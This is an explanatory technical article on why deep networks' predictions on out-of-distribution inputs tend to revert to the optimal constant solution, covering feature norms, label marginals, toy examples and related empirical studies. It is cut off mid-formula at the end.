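# Reversion to the Optimal Constant Solution and Small Feature Norms on Out-of-Distribution Inputs

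## What are the optimal constant solution and the feature norm?

Reversion to the optimal constant solution is a pattern in how deep neural networks respond to unfamiliar inputs. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often move toward one fixed answer. That answer is often close to the best one a model could give without seeing its input. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) named the pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* and reported it for image and text models under several training objectives. They linked it to the observation that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller internal representations than familiar ones.

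Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed in 2016 that image and text classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. This was some evidence against the view, held by many researchers, that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often wrong with high confidence. Kang and colleagues treat the result as one case of a more general tendency.

### Features, heads and norms

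A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, arranged in layers. Training adjusts the parameters so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's output for each training example matches that example's label. It helps to cut the network in two. All the layers except the last turn an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), the feature. The last layer, the head, turns the feature into outputs:

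f(x) = Wφ(x) + b

W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe image classifiers in the same way, with h(x) in place of φ(x). A classifier outputs one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the term Wφ(x) depends on the input, since b is constant.

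The feature norm is the Euclidean length of the feature, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, a toy head with weight matrix W could map a feature φ with four entries to logits for three classes, where the first three entries pass unchanged to the three logits and the fourth has zero weight for every class. The feature φ = (2, 0, 6, 3) has norm √(4 + 0 + 36 + 9) = 7 and gives the logits Wφ = (2, 0, 6). If the fourth entry rises from 3 to 30, the norm rises to about 31 but the logits don't change. The row space of W contains the directions that affect the logits, which here are the first three coordinates. W maps any part of the feature orthogonal to its row space to zero.

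Real heads have many directions in feature space that don't affect the output. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 feature entries and 1,000 logits for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. At least 1,048 dimensions of its feature space therefore have no effect on the output. Softmax adds another, because raising all the logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Features still vary strongly along directions that barely affect the output, so the norm of a feature is only a rough guide to its influence on the prediction. Kang and colleagues plot the size of Wφ(x), the feature after the weights are applied, although their caption refers to the norm of the features.

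Papyan and colleagues measured three families of image network on seven class-balanced datasets, and kept training after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The features of each class clustered more and more tightly around their class mean, and the rows of W aligned with those means once the overall mean was subtracted. They named this neural collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) explains that with C classes, the centred means span only C − 1 directions, so a ten-class problem has nine, however long the feature vector is. Neural collapse describes the features of training inputs and doesn't determine where the features of unfamiliar inputs will fall.

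### What makes an input unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Inputs can be OOD to different degrees. For example, an experimenter can gradually rotate a handwritten digit or add more and more noise to a photograph.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the relation between input and label, P(y|x), stays fixed. The ImageNet-Sketch dataset is an example, since a sketch of a violin is still a violin. Under semantic shift, the test inputs belong to classes that had no training examples. To isolate semantic shift, the paper assembles 31,807 images from 637 classes outside the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen to otherwise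 resemble the training photographs.

The boundary is not always sharp. Suppose a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles receives a cat. Strictly by the definition, the cat belongs to a new class. But the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and Yang and colleagues point out that the cat is then just an unusual animal.

Kang and colleagues define their problem as covariate shift and also assume that the mix of labels does not change much. This affects how to judge the drift toward a constant prediction. A sketch of a violin has a correct label, and a network that makes the same prediction for every sketch has failed to identify it, even if the prediction is cautious. When an object belongs to a new class, no available output is correct, and an uncertain prediction is about the best one can hope for. According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection,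 the task of flagging unfamiliar inputs, has dealt with new classes. Its findings about feature norms may not carry over to sketches and noisy photographs, and findings from those inputs may not carry over to new classes.

### The best prediction without an input

Suppose a model must return the same output f for every input. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the output that gives the lowest average loss on the training data. With N training examples, labels y₁ to y_N and loss function L, Kang and colleagues define it as

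f\* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

The formula depends only on the labels and the loss, not on the inputs or the network's layers or weights, so anyone who has both can compute the OCS before training begins. "Optimal" here means optimal only among constants, as Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference*, and a trained network does far better on familiar data.

The form of the OCS depends on the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, charges a prediction the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the correct class. Let pₖ be the fraction of training examples in class k, and let qₖ be the probability that the constant prediction gives to that class. The average loss is

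−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the label frequencies, which measures how spread out they are and does not depend on q. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. So the best constant prediction is the label marginal, the frequency of each class in the training data.

If half of the training examples belong to class 1, 30 per cent to class 2 and 20 per cent to class 3, the OCS is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Its average loss, with natural logarithms, is 1.03, which is also its entropy. An even split of one third each costs 1.10. A confident bet of 98 per cent on the commonest class, with one per cent on each of the others, costs 2.31, because it pays heavily for the half of the data that it gets wrong. The logits that produce the OCS are not unique. (0.92, 0.41, 0) gives these probabilities,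 and so does (10.92, 10.41, 10), which is why Kang and colleagues speak of several optimal constant solutions that all correspond to one distribution. (Their appendix prints the cross-entropy loss without its minus sign.)

For squared error, a common loss for predicting a number, the optimal constant solution is the mean label. The derivative of the average of (yᵢ − f)² with respect to the constant prediction f is −(2/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f), which is zero when f is the mean label. If a model guesses people's ages from photographs and the training set has four people aged 20, 30, 40 and 70, the best constant guess is 40.

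Gaussian negative log-likelihood (Gaussian NLL) is a regression loss under which the network predicts both a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so that it can express doubt. Up to a constant and a factor of one half, the loss on a label y is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ². Write V for the variance of the labels and ȳ for their mean. The average loss of a constant prediction is then

log σ² + (V + (ȳ − μ)²)/σ²

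The best μ is ȳ for any σ. With μ = ȳ, the expression becomes log σ² + V/σ², and its derivative with respect to σ² is zero when σ² = V. The OCS therefore has the mean and variance of the training labels. For the four ages, the mean is 40 and the variance is 350, so the standard deviation is about 19 years.

The appendix of Kang and colleagues introduces the constant σ as a standard deviation, but its formula is the average squared distance from the mean, which is the variance. With that formula, the model would guess an age of 40 give or take 350 years. *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2024), the conference version of the paper, repeats the error. The error does not affect the argument, which needs only that the spread of all the labels usually exceeds the spread of the labels for any one input.

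When a model trained with cross-entropy or Gaussian NLL falls back on the OCS, its output also indicates uncertainty. Squared error loses this information, since a predicted age of 40 looks the same whether the input is a clear photograph of a 40-year-old or static.

### From a confident class to a constant

The toy head shows how a shrinking feature could bring a prediction to the OCS. Its bias is b = (0.92, 0.41, 0), so softmax(b) is the 50/30/20 label marginal. For the feature φ = (2, 0, 6, 3), the logits are Wφ + b = (2.92, 0.41, 6), and the head gives 95 per cent probability to class 3, the rarest. We then multiply the whole feature by a factor that falls from one to zero.

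| Scale of φ | Feature norm | Logits | Probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | Entropy | Divergence from the OCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | (2.92, 0.41, 6.00) | 4%, 0.4%, 95% | 0.20 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | (1.92, 0.41, 3.00) | 24%, 5%, 71% | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | (1.42, 0.41, 1.50) | 41%, 15%, 44% | 1.01 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | (1.12, 0.41, 0.60) | 48%, 24%, 29% | 1.05 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | (0.92, 0.41, 0) | 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.03 | 0 |

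The last column is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the OCS, the distance that Kang and colleagues use for classifiers, and it decreases from each row to the next. The entropy is slightly higher at a tenth of full size than at zero, because the prediction passes close to an even split on its way from class 3 to class 1. Approaching the OCS is therefore nearly, but not exactly, the same as becoming less certain in this example. A little below a quarter of full size, the preferred class changes from the one that the input supported to the one that was most common in training.

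### Three claims that can come apart

The toy head reverts to the OCS because its bias was picked by hand and its feature was shrunk by hand. For a real network both steps are empirical matters, and the account that Kang and colleagues give contains three claims:

- (A) Features shrink on OOD inputs.
- (B) The model constants produce the OCS. The model constants are the parts of the network that do not depend on the input, chiefly the biases at each layer. To find out what they produce, one sets the input-dependent signal at some late layer to zero and reads off the output.
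- (C) Predictions approach the OCS as inputs become more OOD.

A and B together imply C. If the signal from the input becomes small enough relative to the biases, the output comes close to what the biases produce alone, which by B is the OCS. Without B, shrinking features still lead to a constant, but not the optimal one. For example, with a bias of zero, the toy head would end up predicting one third for each class, whatever the training labels were. If the classes are equally common, that prediction is the OCS, so even a head with no bias reaches it. Balanced classification is therefore a weak test of B, and unequal classes or a regression loss are stronger tests. How training could bring the biases to the right values is a separate question.

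C can also hold without A. Replacing the feature (2, 0, 6, 3) with (0, 0, 0, 7) keeps the norm at 7, but the new feature has no component in the row space, so the output is exactly the OCS. The feature (4, 4, 4, 1) also has norm 7. It does reach the logits, but it raises all three by the same amount, so softmax again returns 50, 30 and 20 per cent. Both replacements change the feature's direction but not its norm. A network whose predictions settle on the OCS may thus have features of any norm, and falling norms do not prove that the predictions go to the OCS.

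C does not hold everywhere either. Kang and colleagues proposed it for high-dimensional inputs such as images, and Rocha and colleagues note that a regression network with a low-dimensional input and no normalization layers, which rescale the signal inside a network, diverges instead. Kang and colleagues tested each claim separately in the networks they studied by measuring the distance between predictions and the OCS, the size of the signal at successive layers, and the output that remains when the signal is zero.

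## Do predictions on unfamiliar inputs drift toward the constant?

The first evidence came from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and it concerned only confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested how well the maximum softmax probability, the probability a classifier gives to its predicted class, separates familiar test examples from unfamiliar inputs. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100.

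A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached an AUROC of 95 per cent against photographs of scenes and 97 per cent against random noise. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the AUROC ranged from 85 to 99 per cent across five kinds of unfamiliar image.

The predictions on unfamiliar images were still far from the OCS. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so the OCS gives each of them 10 per cent. The network's mean top probability was 72 per cent on the scenes and 77 per cent on the noise. The average divergence from an even split was therefore at least 1.09 on the scenes, compared with 2.30 for a completely certain prediction. The digit classifier gave random noise a mean top probability of 91 per cent. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are useful for ranking inputs but poor as direct estimates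 of confidence.

Hendrycks and Gimpel mention a second score in a footnote, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from the uniform distribution. Its results correlated highly with those of the top probability. When all classes are equally common, this divergence measures how far the prediction is from the OCS, so they had measured a special case of claim C, that predictions approach the OCS as inputs become more OOD. Their classifiers' predictions moved toward the OCS but didn't reach it.

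### How Kang and colleagues measured the drift

Kang and colleagues also studied other losses and graded distribution shifts. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested each one on held-out familiar data and at least one unfamiliar set.

| Training data | Network | Loss | Unfamiliar test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | Cross-entropy, squared error | CIFAR-10-C: photographs with synthetic corruptions of varying intensity |
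| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet50 | Cross-entropy, squared error | ImageNet-R (the same classes in other artistic styles) and ImageNet-Sketch |
| OfficeHome, product images | ResNet50 | Cross-entropy, squared error | Photographs, clip art and artworks of the same kinds of object |
| BREEDS living-17 | ResNet18 | Cross-entropy, squared error | The same classes, but different subclasses |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | ResNet18 | Cross-entropy, squared error | The same classes, but different subclasses |
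| Amazon reviews | DistilBERT | Cross-entropy, squared error | Reviews by other users, only those that the model misclassified |
| SkinLesionPixels | ResNet34 | Gaussian NLL | Skin images from another country |
| UTKFace | VGG-style network | Gaussian NLL | Faces with increasing Gaussian blur |

ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional image networks, and DistilBERT is a compact transformer for text. The squared-error models predict the reward for each possible choice rather than the class itself. The reward is +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming the same class for every input gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The OCS for these models is therefore −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining.

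The OOD score estimates how different a test set is from the training data. For images, Kang and colleagues pass the training and test images through a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet and fit a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The score is the average probability this classifier gives that a test input came from the test set. It is 0.5 if the sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. For text, they use a DistilBERT classifier.

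The other number is the distance between predictions and the OCS, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence for cross-entropy and Gaussian NLL and by squared distance for the reward models. Kang and colleagues compute this distance for each input and then average the distances. The order matters because ten confident predictions, one for each class, average to an even split even though each is as far from an even split as possible. The paper's simpler opening illustration shows rotated digits and noisy photographs moving the average prediction toward the OCS, which could happen even if the network made confident, different guesses for each image. The later plots avoid this problem by averaging distances instead of predictions.

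Kang and colleagues describe limits of both numbers. The OOD score can be high even when the inputs are easy for the network. For example, if a network trains on photographs of many cats and dogs and the test set contains only white cats, a linear classifier can easily tell the two sets apart, so the score is high. But white cats are common in the training data, so the network should handle them well. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis concerns how likely the inputs are under the training distribution, while the score measures how easily a classifier can separate two sets. The score also cannot exceed 1, so it doesn't distinguish between two shifts that the linear classifier detects easily, even if one is much more severe.

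The average distance is informative only if the test sets have about the same mix of labels. With the training frequencies of 50, 30 and 20 per cent from the earlier example, a completely certain prediction of the most common class has a divergence of ln 2 = 0.69 from the OCS, while a certain prediction of the rarest class has a divergence of ln 5 = 1.61. If the test set has more of the most common class than the training set, the average distance falls even when the network classifies every input perfectly. This cannot happen under cross-entropy if the training classes are equally common, because every certain prediction is then equally far from the OCS. The problem also occurs in regression, because a confident prediction near the mean label is closer to the OCS than one at the extremes.

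### Images

Kang and colleagues report that predictions came closer to the OCS as the OOD score rose, for both discrete-label losses and across the image datasets. CIFAR-10-C provides the cleanest test because corrupting a photograph doesn't change its label. Any drop in the distance to the OCS as corruption increases must therefore come from the network's response.

The other image datasets contain natural shifts, which are more realistic but coarser. ImageNet has two unfamiliar test sets, OfficeHome has three and each BREEDS dataset has one. The trend for a BREEDS dataset therefore compares only two points, one familiar and one unfamiliar. This comparison can show which way predictions move, but not whether they move steadily or stay the same until the shift becomes severe.

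Kang and colleagues trained each model five times and plotted the variation between runs, which guards against a result that depends on one lucky initialization. All five runs use the same test data, so they don't increase the number of distribution shifts tested. The evidence for a general tendency therefore rests mostly on agreement between datasets that differ in many ways, and much less on the fit within any one of them.

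Predictions also do not always move toward the OCS. *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, an earlier workshop version by Kang, Setlur and colleagues, includes this qualification in its title. The later paper reports that predictions move away from the OCS on adversarially altered digits and on faces with impulse noise.

### Text

Kang and colleagues tested only one text dataset, Amazon reviews. To make the shift larger, they limited its unfamiliar set to new users' reviews that the model had misclassified.

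This filter alone can produce the result. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that classifiers give lower top probabilities to familiar examples they misclassify. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, the top probability separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 82 per cent, without any distribution shift. Selecting misclassified reviews therefore tends to select less confident predictions, which usually lie closer to the label marginal. Comparing misclassified reviews by new users with misclassified reviews by the original users would separate the two effects. A lower distance for the new users would point to the shift.

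The earlier text experiments of Hendrycks and Gimpel don't have this filter. Their IMDB classifier gave a mean top probability of 62 per cent to reviews of consumer products and 63 per cent to short snippets by professional film critics, with AUROCs of 95 and 94. IMDB has as many positive as negative reviews, so the OCS gives each class 50 per cent. The predictions were close to the constant, and much closer than the image classifiers' predictions. But the model was a linear classifier on an average of word vectors, which is very different from a transformer such as DistilBERT.

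Hendrycks and Gimpel also trained a network to tag parts of speech in newspaper text and tested it on tweets and blog posts. The mean top probability was 81 per cent on tweets and 93 per cent on blog posts, and the AUROCs were 80 and 61. They attribute the difference to blogs being closer to newswire in style. The network was less confident on the less familiar text, as the hypothesis requires, but 81 per cent for one tag out of 45 is still far above any single tag's plausible marginal frequency.

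### Regression, and whether outputs merely get smaller

A simpler explanation of the classification results is that a network may just produce smaller outputs on unfamiliar inputs, whatever the best constant is. Cross-entropy results on balanced classes cannot distinguish the two explanations, because smaller logits also bring the probabilities closer to an even split. Rocha and colleagues also point out that softmax probabilities cannot diverge.

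Gaussian NLL distinguishes reversion to the OCS from outputs shrinking toward zero. If the predicted mean and standard deviation both shrank toward zero, predictions would become more certain on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trained models with this loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested them on rotated digits and noisy photographs. The predicted variance rose as the shift grew, as reversion to the OCS requires.

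The argument works if the network outputs the standard deviation directly, as in the formula in the paper's appendix. Some Gaussian regression networks output the logarithm of the variance instead. A confident prediction then corresponds to a large negative output, and moving that output toward zero raises the variance, but only as far as 1. For such a network, a rising variance would not be enough to show drift toward the OCS, and one would have to check the value it reaches. If the labels are the digits 0 to 9 in equal numbers, the OCS has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 8.25, so the log variance would have to pass zero and continue to ln 8.25 = 2.11.

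The predicted mean provides a check that doesn't depend on this choice. Automobiles are class 1 of CIFAR-10. If the class index serves as the numerical label, the mean for automobiles would rise from 1 toward 4.5 if predictions moved toward the OCS, and fall toward 0 if outputs shrank. Kang and colleagues ran this test and report that the predictions moved toward the OCS.

For the reward models, the correct rewards on a familiar CIFAR-10 image are 1 for the right class and −4 for each of the other nine, so their squared distance from the OCS, which is −3.5 for every class, is 4.5² + 9 × 0.5² = 22.5. If the outputs all shrank to zero in proportion, this distance would first dip to about 19, when they had lost about 15 per cent of their size, and then climb steeply to 10 × 3.5² = 122.5. Kang and colleagues instead found that reward predictions on noisy automobile images converged toward the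 OCS. Shrinking outputs cannot explain this, but a shrinking signal inside the network can, if the biases supply the −3.5.

The two regression datasets in the main experiments showed the same trend. In UTKFace, faces are labelled with age, and blurring a face doesn't change the person's age, so the mix of labels stays fixed as the blur increases. In SkinLesionPixels, the task is to predict how many pixels a skin lesion covers, and the unfamiliar images come from patients in another country. The mix of labels may also change between countries, which makes the averaged distance harder to interpret.

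Rocha and colleagues consider drift to the mean in some respects more dangerous than a diverging prediction, because a plausible mid-range value raises less suspicion. They also stress that a network that returns the training mean is outputting a default instead of applying the relation it was supposed to learn.

### Uncertainty in regression under real shifts

If regression networks reliably fell back on the mean and variance of the training labels, their stated uncertainty should hold up fairly well on unfamiliar inputs. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) ran tests relevant to this prediction on a benchmark of eight sets of small images with numerical labels. Kang and colleagues took SkinLesionPixels from that benchmark.

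Gustafsson and colleagues trained ResNet34 networks to compare five common methods, including Gaussian NLL and an ensemble of five Gaussian NLL models. Each method produced intervals that should contain the true label 90 per cent of the time. Before testing, the researchers adjusted the intervals so that coverage on held-out familiar images was exactly 90 per cent. On two synthetic datasets without any shift, coverage on the test images stayed very close to 90 per cent.

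Under real shifts, coverage fell on every dataset for every method. The best coverage on SkinLesionPixels was about 82 per cent, for networks trained on Austrian images and tested on Australian ones. On microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, most methods reached only 55 to 70 per cent. Coverage fell least on satellite images of African countries and on brain scans, where it was 82 to 89 per cent.

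If the predictions had fully reverted to the OCS and the labels had kept their distribution, a Gaussian with the labels' mean and variance would cover roughly 90 per cent of them, provided that they are roughly bell-shaped. Coverage was lower, so the predictions had not fully reverted, or the label distribution had changed too.

Predictions can drift partway toward the OCS and still have poor coverage. The four ages in the earlier example have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of about 19. If the model predicts an age of 40 with a standard deviation of 5 years for a clear photograph, and its typical error is also 5 years, its 90 per cent interval contains the true age 90 per cent of the time. If blurring the photograph raises the predicted standard deviation to 8 years and the typical error to 15, the divergence from the OCS falls from 0.86 to 0.44, which looks like good support for the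 hypothesis. But the 90 per cent interval now contains the true age only 62 per cent of the time, because the error has grown faster than the predicted uncertainty.

For the benchmark, Gustafsson and colleagues report the average interval length on familiar validation images but not on the shifted test images, so their results don't show whether the predicted variance drifted upward there. Any drift was too weak for the intervals to contain the true value as often as they should.

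Some of their datasets fall outside the hypothesis because the distribution of labels changes between training and test. In one, which involves counting cells in synthetic microscope images, the training images contain 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. The Gaussian ensemble's coverage fell to about 59 per cent, and complete reversion to the OCS would not have helped. If the training counts are evenly spread, their mean is 100 and their standard deviation about 29, so a Gaussian 90 per cent interval runs from about 52 to 148 and contains just under half of the test counts. Predicting the best constant for the training labels is therefore cautious only when the test labels are similar.

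Gustafsson and colleagues also increased this shift step by step, and coverage fell with each step. Because the steps widen the range of labels, this result is little evidence of how a network behaves when only the images change.

### Classes of unequal frequency

In classification, the sharpest test of the hypothesis uses classes of unequal frequency, as in long-tailed datasets, which have a few common "head" classes and many rare "tail" classes. In CIFAR-10-LT, a standard example, the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. If the counts fall by a constant factor from one class to the next, the label marginal gives about 40 per cent to the most common class and 0.4 per cent to the rarest. The divergence between an even split and the OCS is then 0.91, large enough to tell them apart.

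*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu et al., 2024) examined three detection methods on CIFAR-10-LT. With all three, the network tended to assign head classes to the unfamiliar images that the method had wrongly accepted as familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition with Calibrated Outlier Class Learning* (Miao, Pang et al., 2023) describes the same tendency.

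We would expect a pull toward common classes if predictions drift to the label marginal, but not if they drift to an even split. However, Liu and colleagues counted only the images that the detectors accepted, which are the ones that looked most familiar to the network. Confident mistakes in favour of a common class also add to the counts, and those predictions are far from the OCS. Distinguishing these mistakes from drift requires the full probabilities, not only the preferred class.

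Another complication is that the benchmark supplies extra images as examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Outlier Exposure, one of the three methods, uses such images to train the network to predict an even split on anything unfamiliar. The network's predictions then can't show what it would have done without that training.

The difference between the two constants also matters for Outlier Exposure. According to *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025), the uniform distribution becomes an ineffective target when the training classes are long-tailed. The paper adds a separate class for outliers rather than switching to the label marginal, and it sorts the outliers into those that resemble head classes, those that resemble tail classes and neutral ones. This sorting would be impossible if the network gave every unfamiliar image the same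 prediction. Miao and colleagues also object to fitting a fixed distribution to outliers, because the real outliers are unknown in advance.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, give the most direct argument that predictions on unfamiliar inputs match the label marginal. They assume that the features of an unfamiliar input X are statistically independent of the familiar classes Y, so P(Y | X) = P(Y), the class frequencies. They also assume that the network's softmax output equals P(Y | X). A trained network approximates the class probabilities where it has data, but the derivation doesn't show that it does so elsewhere. Liu and colleagues cite this paper for the premise that unfamiliar inputs get higher probabilities for head classes, so the two papers aren't independent support for it.

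Jiang and colleagues also built long-tailed training sets from ImageNet, trained a ResNet101 on the most unequal one and tested detection on four sets of photographs whose classes don't occur in ImageNet. In detection scores that measure how far a prediction lies from an even split, they replaced the even split with the label marginal and changed nothing else. GradNorm, a score that uses the gradient of this distance, improved from an average AUROC of 71.3 to 76.1 per cent. The maximum softmax probability improved from 60.0 to 60.7 per cent.

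The GradNorm result supports the hypothesis, since the label marginal was the better reference point for unfamiliar images. The result for the maximum softmax probability is evidence against it. The modified score takes the network's probability for each class, subtracts the frequency of that class in the training data and keeps the largest difference. The probabilities and the frequencies each sum to one, so the largest difference is never negative, and it is zero only if the prediction equals the label marginal. If the predictions for the unfamiliar photographs had reached the OCS, all of these photographs would have had the lowest possible score, and the AUROC would have been close to 100 per cent. It was 60.7 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

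On images of textures, one of the four sets, the ordinary maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 43 per cent. More often than not, the network was more confident about a texture than about a familiar photograph. This may be partly because the network has few examples of the rare classes among the familiar photographs and gives them uncertain predictions. The result still contradicts the simple pattern of Hendrycks and Gimpel, in which unfamiliar inputs get lower confidence.

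All four sets contain new classes, but Kang and colleagues state their hypothesis for inputs from classes seen in training. A closer test would train a network on long-tailed classes without any outlier images, gradually corrupt the test photographs, and measure whether each prediction is nearer to the label marginal or to an even split across classes.

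## How do shrinking features produce a constant prediction?

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to a mismatch between the network's weights and the features of unfamiliar inputs. During training, each weight matrix comes to respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of the training inputs lie mostly in those directions. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly in other directions, to which the weights barely respond. Each layer therefore passes on a weaker signal than it would for a familiar input, and the gap tends to widen toward the output. Eventually the biases dominate, and the prediction settles near the output they produce alone.

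They write the network, from any chosen layer onward, as

f(x) = g(a(Wφ(x) + b))

Here φ(x) is the feature entering the layer, W and b are the layer's weights and biases, a is the activation function and g stands for all the later layers. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. As in the head, only the signal Wφ(x) depends on the input, so every input for which this signal is zero produces the output g(a(b)).

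### How weights and features come to share directions

The singular value decomposition of a matrix shows which directions it responds to. It gives perpendicular unit vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, the singular vectors, and a singular value sᵢ for each of them, such that

‖Wφ‖² = Σᵢ sᵢ² (vᵢ·φ)²

The dot product vᵢ·φ is the component of the feature along vᵢ. The larger the singular value for that direction, the more this component adds to the signal, and it adds nothing if the singular value is zero. The mechanism requires weights to be low-rank in a loose sense, meaning that a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

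The form of the gradient gives one reason to expect weights and training features to overlap. For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δφᵀ, where δ is the column vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs. Each row of this matrix is a multiple of φ, so plain gradient descent can change the rows of W only within the space that the training features span. In directions orthogonal to that space, W keeps its random initial values. Weight decay gradually shrinks these toward zero, because it reduces all the weights slightly at every step.

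This argument is only approximate. Features change while the network trains, and some optimizers rescale each entry of the update separately, which moves the rows out of the span of the features. Adam, which Kang and colleagues used for their MNIST network, does this. Weight decay can't be essential to the shrinking, because they trained their age-prediction network without it and the features at the internal layer they plotted still got smaller as they blurred the faces.

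Training also concentrates the features. Neural collapse in the last hidden layer is an extreme case. According to *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026), training in this case also suppresses the directions orthogonal to the class means. Kang and colleagues extend the idea to earlier layers. They argue that depth and width make the weights more strongly low-rank, and they support this with a theorem about simplified networks.

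Kang and colleagues hypothesize that unfamiliar features tend to fall outside the narrow set of directions where the weights and training features are concentrated, because training did not optimize the network for such inputs. The concentration alone does not imply this, and they test it with measurements.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose every layer of a small network multiplies its input by the matrix diag(1, 0.5), which leaves the first coordinate unchanged and halves the second. The network has no biases or activation functions yet. The familiar input is (1, 0), which lies along the direction with the larger singular value. The unfamiliar input is (0.6, 0.8). Both inputs have norm 1.

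| Layers applied | Familiar feature | Norm | Unfamiliar feature | Norm | Share of the unfamiliar feature's squared norm along the first direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 36% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | 69% |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | 90% |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.61 | 97% |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.6, 0.05) | 0.60 | 99% |

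The unfamiliar feature shrinks only because of its direction. Most of the shrinkage occurs in the first layer, and the norm never falls below 0.6, however many layers we add. The repeated layers remove the second coordinate, so the feature turns toward the familiar direction and shrinks less with each layer.

If the layers are exactly rank-one, an unfamiliar input loses signal relative to a familiar one only at the first layer. Replacing 0.5 with 0 turns the unfamiliar input into (0.6, 0) at the first layer, and no later layer changes it. The relative loss is also limited to the first layer in any chain of rank-one linear layers, even if the layers respond to different directions. A rank-one matrix has the form W = s u vᵀ, so the first layer turns an input x into s₁(v₁·x)u₁. After that, the input affects the result only through the number v₁·x, which every later layer multiplies by a factor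 that is the same for all inputs. The ratio between the unfamiliar and the familiar signal therefore stays at its first-layer value.

A decaying spectrum, in which the smaller singular values are not zero, spreads the signal loss over several layers, as in the table. But in a chain of identical layers like this one, the loss still levels off, so a decaying spectrum alone does not make the unfamiliar signal keep weakening relative to the familiar one.

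A nonlinearity can shrink a weak signal all the way to zero. Suppose each layer takes a single number z, multiplies it by 1.25, adds a bias of −0.25 and applies ReLU. A signal of 1 from a familiar input stays at 1, but a signal of 0.6 shrinks to 0.5, 0.375, 0.22, 0.02 and, after the fifth layer, 0. The negative bias subtracts the same amount from strong and weak signals, so weak ones lose a larger fraction at each layer. Once the signal reaches zero, the output depends only on the biases.

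ReLU can also change a feature's direction by setting some of its entries to zero. After passing through one layer, the feature may then lie partly outside the directions the next layer responds to, and lose norm again. This cannot happen in the linear example, because every layer there responds to the same directions.

### What the measurements show

Kang and colleagues measured three quantities in two image networks. One was a four-layer network for MNIST digits, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, which they tested on digits rotated by increasing angles. The other was a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10 photographs, which they tested with increasing noise. For the size of the signal, they compared its average squared norm on the shifted inputs with the same average on the training distribution:

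E over OOD inputs of ‖Wφ(x)‖² / E over training inputs of ‖Wφ(x)‖²

In the two-dimensional example, this ratio is 0.52 after one layer and 0.36 after many. In the real networks, the ratio in the later layers consistently fell as the rotation or noise increased. It also fell further as the features passed through more layers, whereas in a chain of rank-one linear layers, the later layers would only carry forward the loss from one layer.

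To test whether the loss comes from the direction of the features, they took the top singular vectors of the weight matrix at one layer as the columns of a matrix V and calculated

‖φᵀVVᵀ‖² / ‖φ‖²

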